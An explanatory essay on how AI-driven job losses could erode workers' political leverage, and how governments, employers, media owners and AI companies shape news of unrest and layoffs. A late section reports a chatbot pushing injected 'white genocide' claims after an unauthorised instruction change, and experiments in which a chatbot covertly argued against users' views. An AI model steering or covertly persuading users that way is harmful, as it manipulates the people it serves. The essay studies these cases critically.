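1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because they can't function without human labour and thought.
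3. If they need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one spreads to the others, as when companies use economic power to shape laws.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may lose control of resources and events, and eventually the means to survive.

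The third claim is a matter of degree, so influence could start to shrink during the interim period. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws that few voters could follow. But the sixth claim holds only if AI keeps advancing until people are hardly needed anywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If robotics stalled for decades, manual workers would remain indispensable and the process might stop halfway.

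### When would a revolt pay?

In *Our Argument* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish de facto power, which comes from force or numbers, from de jure power, which institutions such as elections give people. Their theory concerns countries where a rich minority rules and the poor majority can't vote but can revolt.

In the simple version that Acemoglu (2019), in *Institutional Change and Democratization*, presents, the rich receive a share θ of national income. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, and the poor divide what is left. The poor receive 1 − θ without a revolt and 1 − μ after one, so they gain from revolting if

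θ > μ

In other words, revolt pays when the rich hold a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy.

Suppose national income is 100, the rich are a tenth of the population and receive 50, and a revolt would destroy 40. The poor have 50 now and would have 60 after a revolt. The smallest transfer that prevents a revolt is therefore 10, or θ − μ, if collecting taxes costs nothing and the threat is permanent. A 25% tax on everyone, returned in equal payments, would transfer this amount, because the poor would pay 12.5 and get back 22.5.

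The rich might prefer repression if it costs them less than the transfer, which takes a fifth of their income. The table shows what happens if the labour share falls by 20 points and the rich receive all the lost wages, or if automated policing makes a revolt more destructive.

| Case | Income of the rich | Destroyed by revolt | Smallest transfer | Income of the poor afterwards | Cost below which the rich prefer repression |
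|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 20% of their income |
| Labour share falls | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 43% of their income |
| Revolt destroys more | 50 | 60 | 0 | 50 | No threat to repress |
| Both changes | 70 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 14% of their income |

The rich must pay more to keep the peace when the labour share falls, and less when policing is automated. When both happen, they pay the same 10 as at the start, but the poor end up with a third less. Automated policing also makes repression cheaper because it requires fewer officers, and the rich can worry less about officers' loyalty.

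It could also make revolts fail. If a failed revolt did as much damage as a successful one and left the rich's share unchanged, a revolt at the starting point would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were at least two in three. After the fall in the labour share alone, a chance of two in seven would be enough. Desperate people may therefore take risks that better-paid people would not.

A temporary threat makes agreement harder because the rich can stop paying once it passes. Suppose the poor have a chance to revolt in one year out of four, and value next year's income at 95% of this year's. The rich would have to hand over about 35 in each threatening year, instead of 10 a year under a constant threat. If the chance came only one year in ten, they would have to hand over 69, which is more than they have. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*,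 argue that elites gave people the vote to make a promise of future redistribution that would be hard to take back.

Some historical evidence supports this theory. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research showing that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended voting rights when the signs of a revolutionary threat were stronger. It also describes how Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over. But in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) argue that democracy's survival depends on competition between economic elites, not on a struggle between rich and poor.

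The model leaves out much that would matter in the interim period. Citizens of a democracy can vote for higher taxes without revolting. Each person may also stay at home and hope that others will take the risk of revolting. And because the model has only two groups, it can't represent a government that keeps the peace by raising the pay of police, soldiers and electricity workers while offering displaced office workers very little.

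A smaller labour share doesn't have to mean lower pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, a technology that reduced the labour share would raise wages. If national income doubled from 100 to 200 while the poor's share fell from 50% to 30%, their income would rise from 50 to 60, but in the model a revolt would give them 120. Whether people are content might depend on whether they compare their pay with last year's or with the owners' gains.

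### Is this the last chance to bargain?

Workers have reason to bargain early, while they can still enforce the promises they win. The paper *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests asking for institutions rather than one-off payments. A union has to strike again for each new bonus, but a law won through a strike can stay in force after the strike ends.

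The main objection is that people can vote whether or not their work is needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this. They can't strike, yet in most rich democracies they receive a large share of public spending, partly because so many of them vote. But younger voters want pensions to exist when they grow old, while the owners of AI companies may not expect ever to need unemployment support.

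Leicht takes a position between two views of what would follow full automation. What he calls the "thin veneer" view is that welfare and democracy rest on people's power to withhold work and would disappear with it. The "deep utopia" view is that a rich enough society would share its wealth anyway. Leicht expects institutions to keep working for some time out of habit and shared values, then to decay slowly as the wealthy stop feeling that they share other people's risks. By then, the majority might have no means of rebuilding those institutions. He doubts that giving everyone some computing power would help, because a government that needed nothing from people could take it away.

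A coup can also take away people's votes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that very unequal democracies are more likely to suffer coups because the rich have more to gain from escaping taxes. They don't consider coups a serious threat in established rich democracies. A fall in the labour share would make such a coup more tempting, but as long as armies consist of people, its leaders would still need soldiers willing to carry it out.

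The interim period could therefore be the last time that workers can back up their votes with strikes, though votes will probably still count afterwards. Manual workers have their own reason to strike for more than raises, because a 25-year-old electrician may have most of her career ahead of her when robots learn to wire a house. She would then need the same protection that a displaced accountant needs now.

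## Why do governments restrict news in times of unrest?

Governments restrict news in times of unrest mainly because news helps discontented people act together. Protesting is less risky if thousands of others turn out too, and people need news to learn that so many others share their discontent. Restrictions have often slowed protest movements without ending them, and sudden bans have sometimes brought more people onto the streets.

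### What people learn from the news

A clerk who has lost her job may not know how many other clerks have lost theirs, whether they blame the government, or whether they would come to a demonstration. She learns from a report of mass dismissals that she isn't alone, and from a photograph of a crowded square that others will act. She also knows that other readers have seen the same photograph.

Social media had this effect in Russia during the protests of 2011. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook. VK spread first among students at its founder's university, so some cities got it early because they happened to have more students there when it started. The researchers used these chance differences to estimate that a 10% increase in VK's reach raised the probability of a protest in a city by 4.6%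 and the number of protesters by 19%.

Enikolopov and colleagues think VK increased protests by making them easier to organise. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which fits this explanation, since people on different networks can't easily find each other. VK probably didn't cause protests by spreading criticism, because it also increased support for the government.

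However, people aren't always more likely to join a protest when they expect a bigger crowd. In *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they would attend a protest and how many others they expected to go. The day before the protest, the researchers told a random subset of the students how many people were actually planning to go. Students who raised their estimate of the turnout became less likely to attend. The protest was an established annual march, so a student could reasonably think it would go well without her. Crowd size matters more for safety at protests where the police may shoot.

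### How a weak government can look strong

In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, Edmond (2013) models a government that falls only if enough citizens rise against it. Citizens don't know exactly how strong the government is, and propaganda can make it look stronger than it is.

Suppose 100 people want to remove a government whose police can hold back a certain number of protesters. Each person hears a separate report of that number, which may be up to 10 too high or too low. People join only if they think the uprising has at least a 60% chance of success. If every number seemed equally likely before the reports, people will join when they hear a number below 38, and the government will fall if its police can hold back fewer than 40 protesters.

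These two figures are consistent with each other. If the police can hold back exactly 40 people, the reports are spread evenly from 30 to 50, so 40% of people hear a number below 38 and 40 turn out, exactly as many as the police can hold back. Someone who hears exactly 38 knows that the true number is between 28 and 48, and the government would fall in 60% of that range. Anyone who hears a higher number stays at home, partly because others have probably heard high numbers too.

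Now suppose the police can hold back only 35 people. With honest reports, 65 people turn out and the government falls. If propaganda adds 7 to every report, only 30 turn out and the government survives, although just as many people want it gone.

This assumes that people believe the reports, but in Edmond's model they know that governments exaggerate and can't tell by how much. A government that could hold back 60 people has no need to exaggerate, while one that could hold back only 10 would have to add 36 to every report, which may not be worth the effort. Governments close to the threshold gain the most from exaggerating. Someone who hears a report of 42 therefore can't tell whether the government is fairly strong and honest or weak and exaggerating.

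In this model, new sources of news make a government easier to overthrow because the government has to influence each one. The exception is a government that can control many sources almost as easily as a few.

### Why many newspapers are hard to buy

A government can also pay the press to stay silent, without any censorship law. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, set out what this media capture would cost. In their model, n news outlets all have proof that the government is bad. Staying in office is worth r to the government. An outlet that publishes the story alone earns a from its larger audience, and outlets that publish together share that amount. Favours are hard to deliver secretly and legally, so giving an outlet a benefit worth 1 costs the government τ. It can afford to silence the whole press if

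n × τ × a ≤ r

To silence five outlets, the government must pay each of them a, the full amount an outlet would earn if it alone published the story. A fifth of a, which each would earn if all five published, is not enough, because once four have agreed to stay silent, the fifth could publish alone and earn all of a. Paying most of the outlets is useless, because in the model a single report informs all the voters.

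The table starts with r = 100, a = 10 and τ = 2, and then changes one value at a time.

| Case | Cost of silencing one outlet | Most outlets the government can afford to silence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5 |
| Favours are easier to deliver (τ = 1) | 10 | 10 |
| Audiences bring in less money (a = 4) | 8 | 12 |
| Staying in office is worth more (r = 200) | 20 | 10 |

A government can probably do favours for an outlet most easily when the state owns it, or when its owner has other businesses that depend on government decisions. It can offer less to silence an outlet that earns little from its audience. The model is about elections, but unrest could similarly make silence more valuable to a government, since a damaging report might bring out a crowd the same evening.

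Buying the media's silence can be expensive. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept detailed records of his bribes. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

Across 88 countries, Besley and Prat found that leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, and 5.2 years elsewhere. This doesn't prove that state ownership of newspapers keeps leaders in power, because a leader who lasts longer also has more time to take them over.

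Having many news outlets may protect less against government capture than the formula implies. In one extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the government needs to pay only the few that are good enough to uncover the story. Governments have long raised the cost of starting an outlet, which makes capture more likely in another extension, where new outlets can enter the market.

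### What Chinese censors remove

China's government makes internet companies do much of the censoring and can fine them or shut them down if they fail. This lets it control many sources with little effort, as Edmond's model requires. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% of posts, usually within 24 hours.

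The researchers studied a random sample of about 127,000 posts from a set of 3.7 million on 85 topics. They found 87 bursts of posting and traced each to a real event. When the event involved a protest, a crowd or someone known for organising protests, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. For bursts about government policy and other news, the share was 1 and 4 points lower, respectively, than at other times.

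Chinese censors removed about 80% of posts about three sensitive events, including protests in Inner Mongolia, whether the posts criticised the state or praised it. They removed only about 10% of posts about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. A post that called a named city government shameless and greedy stayed up. But the censors cracked down on a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which was unrelated to politics but had sent crowds rushing to the shops.

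Many Chinese websites also hold posts for review before publishing them, and the first study couldn't see those posts. King, Pan and Roberts therefore ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They wrote 1,200 posts, for and against the government, and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly assigning the posts to accounts. The sites held 40% of the posts for review. Censors were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to block or remove posts about protests and similar events than posts about other political news. Whether a post supported or opposed the government again made no clear difference.

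Leaders have a reason to tolerate complaints, which tell them which local officials are making people angry. But the tolerance in these studies may be narrower than it looks. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, note that many of the posts from 2011 coincided with official campaigns that had invited criticism of proposed policies. They think the evidence supports only a more cautious version of the claim. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of Chinese media censorship, cites Tai (2014), who argues that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Researchers also cannot count the posts that people were too frightened to write, whether they run experiments or download existing posts.

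### Ruling by reputation

Rulers who manage information well may need less violence. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) uses data on leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% among leaders who took office in the 1970s to 16% among those who did so in the 2000s.

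In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) explain how an autocrat who relies on controlling information stays in power. People judge him by their living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media, and they overthrow him if they conclude that he is incompetent. To prevent this, he can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the elite's silence. Visible brutality is risky because it undermines his image as a capable leader.

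When an aide suggested threatening to kill the owner of a television station, Montesinos instead had the owner stripped of his Peruvian citizenship. Peru restricted foreign ownership of the media, so the owner lost control of the station without any open censorship.

Mass displacement of office workers would lower living standards, the one signal that such a ruler can't easily hide with propaganda, and would anger many of the people best able to explain the decline. But an unemployed lawyer might also accept a minor government post that she would once have refused, so the ruler could buy off each person more cheaply, though there would be more of them. The ruler could also use force, as Turkey's government did when it detained tens of thousands of people after an attempted coup in 2016.

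### Britain taxes the news

Britain restricted its press partly by making newspapers too expensive for workers. In August 1819, a few years after the Luddite attacks, cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd calling for parliamentary reform and killed at least 15 people. Many in the crowd were handloom weavers, whose trade was in decline. Parliament responded in December with the Six Acts. Two dealt with the press, and the other four restricted meetings, banned military drilling, allowed searches for weapons and sped up trials.

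One of the press acts increased the punishment for seditious writing. The other extended the newspaper stamp duty of four pence a copy to cheap political papers that had avoided it by printing opinion instead of news. Their publishers also had to provide a bond of £300 in London or £200 elsewhere, which kept poorer publishers out. William Cobbett, whose twopenny paper had sold tens of thousands of copies, raised his price to sixpence.

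Protest died down in the early 1820s, but food also became cheaper and work easier to find, so the acts alone don't explain the decline. When unrest returned in 1830 with the Captain Swing riots and a new campaign for the vote, publishers began to ignore the duty. Henry Hetherington launched the *Poor Man's Guardian* in 1831 at a penny a copy. A legal newspaper cost about seven pence, nearly a tenth of a handloom weaver's weekly pay by Crafts's figures for 1830. The authorities prosecuted more than 700 people for selling unstamped papers and jailed Hetherington, but others kept selling them.

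In 1836 Parliament cut the stamp duty on newspapers to a penny and strengthened enforcement. This made legal papers cheaper and illegal ones riskier, and most of the unstamped press soon disappeared. Radical journalism continued in the legal press. The *Northern Star*, founded in 1837, paid the duty and became the main newspaper of Chartism, a mass movement for the right to vote. Parliament abolished the remaining duty in 1855.

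### Japan jails its editors

In Japan, some of the people losing their positions ran the newspapers. Many early editors came from samurai families, and several had served the government that fell in 1868. From 1874 their papers carried a heated debate over whether Japan should have an elected parliament. In June 1875, when the samurai had already lost much of their status and were about to lose their stipends, the government issued two press laws.

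The Newspaper Ordinance required publishers to get official permission, made editors responsible for what they printed and punished calls to overthrow the government. The Libel Law punished attacks on officials' reputations even when the attacks were true. Courts jailed dozens of journalists over the next few years. Some papers hired "prison editors", whose main duty was to serve jail sentences while the real editors kept working. In 1876 the government gave itself the power to shut down papers it considered a threat to public order.

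The press laws did not prevent the Satsuma rebellion of 1877, whose leaders relied on personal loyalty and local schools more than on newspapers. Demand for war news increased newspaper sales. The campaign for a parliament kept growing, and in 1881 the government promised one by 1890. It kept its promise but left strict press laws in place. As in Britain, restriction may have given the government time, but it still had to make concessions.

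### When restriction backfires

A sudden ban can anger people who had no interest in politics, and it shows everyone that the government is worried. People may also go outside to find out what is happening. Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, in the first week of mass protests. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protests then spread to more parts of Cairo. But organisers had already called large demonstrations for that day, so the shutdown may not have caused all of the spread.

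Evidence from India suggests that shutdowns can change the kind of protest as well as its size. Jan Rydzak compared days with and without shutdowns in 2016 and found that violent protest increased when the network was down, while the effect on peaceful protest was less clear. Peaceful marches need much more organisation than riots, and organising is harder without phones.

Bans can also teach people how to get around censorship. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, many users installed software to reach it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that these people then used the same software to reach other blocked sites, including Twitter and Wikipedia.

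People seem to react much less to censorship they are used to. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software to bypass censorship, and most showed little interest in foreign news until the researchers encouraged them to read it. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* describes Zirui Yang's related proposal that censoring harmless material along with political material makes censorship seem normal.

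In September 2025, Nepal's government suddenly blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. People were not used to such bans. About a fifth of young workers were unemployed, and many families depended on these services to talk to relatives working abroad. Young people were already sharing videos of politicians' children living in luxury. The ban caused widespread anger, but it did not stop people from organising, because TikTok had registered and stayed available.

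On 8 September police fired on protesters in Kathmandu and other towns, and at least 19 people died. The government lifted the social media ban that night, but the prime minister resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. More than 70 people died in all. The ban probably triggered the protests rather than being their underlying cause, since protesters were also angry about corruption. The shootings then brought out many more people.

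Nepal's case is also unusual. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and very few governments fell. In November 2019 Iran's government cut off internet access for nearly the whole country for about a week while its forces killed hundreds of protesters, and it stayed in power. Shutdowns that backfire attract more attention than those that keep people at home, so the famous cases make backfiring look more common than it is.

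A complete network shutdown could do much more damage during the interim period. If AI running in distant data centres did most office work, cutting the network would stop payrolls, hospital records and the government's own administration along with the protesters' messages. A government would then have more reason to remove particular posts, or to win over the owners of news outlets and platforms, than to switch everything off.

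## Who could control news about job losses today?

Governments, employers, media owners and AI companies all influence what people learn about job losses, but none of them could hide a very large wave of losses for long. People would see friends and colleagues lose work whatever the news reported. Slow losses are easier to hide, because people need statistics to tell a bad year from an ordinary one. Influencing whom people blame for job losses is even easier than hiding slow ones.

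### China's missing unemployment rate

In June 2023, unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities reached 21.3%, the third monthly record in a row. On 15 August, the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the rate. According to Gordon (2023), the bureau wanted more research on whether to count students who look for work before graduating as unemployed. Its spokesman said the age group included more than 65 million students (Cheng, *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate*, 2023). The decision deprived universities of information about the job market their graduates were entering (Times Higher Education, *China pauses youth unemployment updates amid graduate jobs crisis*, 2023).

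China resumed publishing its youth unemployment rate in January 2024, this time excluding students, and the first figure was 14.9%. The government called the new method more accurate. Some economists said they couldn't judge the number without past figures calculated the same way, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024).

Leaving students out of the youth unemployment rate can lower it even if nobody finds a job. Suppose 100 young people have jobs or are looking for them. Of these, 80 have left education, and 12 of the 80 are unemployed. The other 20 are students, and 9 of them are unemployed. The unemployment rate is 21% with students (21 / 100) and 15% without them (12 / 80).

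The bureau has a reasonable argument, since a student who wants weekend shifts is in less trouble than a graduate with no income. But international guidelines count both as unemployed, and the bureau stopped publishing only after three record months. That summer a Peking University economist, Zhang Dandan, estimated that the true rate might be as high as 46.5% if it included young people who had given up looking for work and lived off their parents. Her article soon disappeared from the website that published it.

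China has published bad figures since then. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the youth rate reached 18.9% in August 2026, equalling the highest under the new method. It was 17.2% in October, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). But the bureau released October's overall rate of 5.1% two days before the youth rate, along with a steady 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59. *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported those two numbers but not the youth rate, which anyone could look up but most readers probably wouldn't.

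### A dismissal in Washington

On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and lowered its figures for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. He accused her of manipulating the report but offered no evidence. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the president wanted his own people at the bureau to make the numbers more transparent and reliable.

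The bureau routinely revises its estimates. It bases the first one on the employers who reply in time, then corrects it as more replies arrive. Unusually large corrections can mean that too few employers answer promptly, which is a real weakness but not fraud.

The aftermath was milder than many economists had feared. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed a career economist, Brett Matsumoto, by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Hours before the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. It had also reported job losses in several months. Mutikani writes that there has been no evidence of manipulation.

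Neglect may have damaged the bureau more than interference has. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A 43-day government shutdown stopped it from collecting the data for October 2025, so for the first time in its history it published no unemployment rate for a month. The administration is also removing job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, fears that these will include statisticians. Statisticians who could be fired over an unwelcome number might choose whichever of two defensible methods gives the more flattering result, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

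### Figures that nobody collects

America's monthly surveys record whether people have lost their jobs, but not whether software now does the work, so there is no official figure on jobs lost to automation for anyone to suppress. The official count of hiring is broken down by industry, not by age or occupation, so it can't show whether law firms have stopped hiring juniors. Official figures can miss gains too. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* warns that jobs emerging from new technologies can be hard to capture in standard data.

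Private companies hold much of the evidence that fills these gaps. The study of young workers in exposed occupations used payroll records from ADP and usage data from Anthropic's Claude. Either company could stop sharing its data at any time, and the public would lose one of its best early signs of displacement without any government censorship.

### OpenAI's economists

In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, had left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees quit over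 the dispute.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but should "build solutions" as well as publish research on them, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*. He reasoned that OpenAI shares responsibility for the results of AI because it puts AI into the world. This position is respectable, but it could also justify withholding a bad finding until the company has a solution to announce with it. WIRED's account relied mostly on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI withheld.

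OpenAI has since published estimates of how many jobs AI puts at risk, which suggests that it isn't determined to bury bad news. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts more than 900 occupations by how much of the work AI can do, whether the job still needs a person, and whether lower prices would bring in enough new customers to keep everyone busy. Jobs at relatively high risk of automation in the short term made up 18% of American employment, or about 27 million jobs. Another 24% were in occupations where employment may fall even though the work still needs some people. Only 12% were in occupations that could grow because of AI.

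But OpenAI still controlled how the research was done. The study used OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, to judge which jobs need people and how demand would respond to lower prices, then compared the results with ChatGPT usage data that only OpenAI holds. Richmond says the categories are not forecasts of job losses. A study that counted staff at OpenAI's business customers before and after they bought its products would be more awkward for the company.

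### When employers blame AI, and when they don't

Employers have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal AI's part in layoffs, because investors, staff and regulators may prefer different explanations. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers already use AI to justify smaller workforces without proof that it has replaced the people who left. The paper draws on existing research and has no new data. One of its examples is Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. In October, Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts, and Jassy then said the reason was the company's culture and not, for the moment, AI.

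Chinese employers have a stronger reason to keep quiet about AI. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou published a ruling against a technology company that had dismissed a worker after AI automated his job and he refused a demotion. The court decided that companies can't dismiss people simply to replace them with AI (Fortune, 2026). An employer who openly blames AI therefore risks losing in court. Technology firms use the vaguer word "optimisation", according to *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* (Chen, 2026). Officials have reportedly warned employers against cutting jobs openly, according to *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same layoff might therefore count as an AI layoff in California and as a reorganisation in Hangzhou.

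In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making large American employers report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Their bill would also cover jobs that employers leave unfilled because of AI, which matters because most of the missing office workers were never hired. But the reports would depend on employers' honesty. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies announcing mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a cause. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked it. Employers would find it harder to evade a question about how many people they employ in each occupation and age group, because the answer requires no opinion about the cause.

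### China's campaigns against gloom

China's internet regulator has repeatedly told platforms to remove pessimistic posts. Fortune (2023) reported a campaign against gloomy short videos in December 2023. In September 2025 the regulator began a two-month campaign whose targets included claims that studying and hard work are useless, according to the BBC's *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet*. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports that mockery of "bizarre bosses" was among the material flagged as negative.

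The state's defence of the campaign resembles complaints about social media in other countries. The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics* quotes an editorial by the state broadcaster CCTV, which accepted that tiredness and anxiety are real and deserve respect but objected to people exaggerating them to attract viewers. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group critical of Beijing, argues that the campaign treats genuine discontent as malice or foreign manipulation. A graduate who writes that hard work is useless may be describing her own experience of 200 rejected applications.

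Chinese censors removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025, according to a December 2026 article by the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, published in translation in Cowhig's *2026* (2026). That is about 450,000 items a day. The total is a poor measure of political censorship because the campaigns that produced it also dealt with such things as toxic fan groups. The most recent campaign removed 5.61 million items in a crackdown on AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar material and impersonation, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). But Zhuang is open about the political purpose, quoting President Xi Jinping's warning that the party can't stay in power over the long term if it fails the test of the internet.

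Censorship is itself office work, and AI has made it cheaper. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI tools when human reviewers could no longer keep up with the number of posts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Yet Chinese people still discuss AI layoffs in public. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu accusing employers of using AI as an excuse to avoid severance pay. The official trade union newspaper has warned that 70 million jobs face displacement. Farquharson's *China's AI Jobs Problem* (2026) finds state media promoting data labelling and AI video as exciting new careers. But it also reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines in October telling local governments to be careful about how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI. So the state permits discussion of job losses but discourages despair about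 them. King, Pan and Roberts's findings suggest it would be much less tolerant of a post urging laid-off programmers to gather in a public square.

### Owners and newsrooms in America

American governments can't order newspapers to make their coverage more positive, but a few owners control a growing share of the news, and several of them also have money in AI. David Ellison's company Skydance took over Paramount, which owns CBS News, in August 2025. Regulators had approved the deal about three weeks after Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over a CBS interview. Paramount said the settlement and the sale were unrelated, and Ellison says he wants CBS to serve the broad political middle. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN.

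Ellison's father, Larry, helped finance these purchases. He co-founded Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and has a 15% stake in the venture that now runs TikTok in the United States. Elon Musk owns both the social network X and an AI developer. Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*, while Amazon, which he founded, sells AI and has cut office jobs. All three men have a financial interest in how the public sees automation. This conflict of interest does not prove that any of them has suppressed a story about it. The risk of suppression is greatest for stories that no rival covers, because an owner who suppresses news that everyone else is reporting mainly loses readers.

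The larger problem may be a shortage of reporters. Newsroom jobs at American newspapers fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, long before AI could write an article. In February 2026 the *Washington Post* cut about a third of its staff. Its editor blamed years of losses and a steep fall in readers arriving from search engines, which increasingly answer questions with AI summaries.

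Journalists are office workers, so AI could reduce both the number of office jobs and the number of reporters covering the losses. The gaps in coverage would be uneven. Reporters in New York will notice when their friends in publishing lose work, and may exaggerate how typical it is. If an insurer in a small town stops hiring clerks and the local paper has closed, the story may never be reported.

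### News from a chatbot

Chatbots were still a minor source of news in 2025. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries, 7% of people and 15% of those under 25 used them for news each week. Pew found that about 9% of American adults got news from them at least sometimes. The share has probably grown since, and many more people read AI summaries at the top of search results without thinking of this as using a chatbot.

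These answers were often unreliable. In a mid-2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Missing or misleading sources were the most common fault, and 20% of the answers had major factual errors, including out-of-date information. Today's models are much more capable, so the error rate is probably lower now. Employment news is still easy to get wrong, because the first widely reported figure may be revised a month later. An assistant that accurately quotes a reputable newspaper could still mislead its user with an outdated figure.

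A company can also change what its chatbot tells everyone at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to start publishing them. Users noticed within hours because the replies were bizarre. It would be harder to notice if a chatbot always mentioned interest rates first when asked why companies were laying people off.

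Such steering would change people's minds more if they entered into an argument with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that hidden persuasion worked poorly. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

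The covert chatbot could influence people only when the subject came up, and most people don't often ask an assistant about economic policy. An unemployed person asking for help with job applications might raise it every day, so the effect on her could be larger. Years of exposure could also have a larger effect than the experiment's eight weeks did. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that an AI company could covertly persuade a whole country to stop being angry about jobs. Open persuasion is far more powerful, but people know it is happening and can end the conversation.

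### How many losses could go unnoticed?

Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding. About 160 of his colleagues lost their jobs too, Chan and Fu (2026) report in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*. No censor could keep that news from those workers or their families, but they might not know whether the layoff was part of a wider trend.

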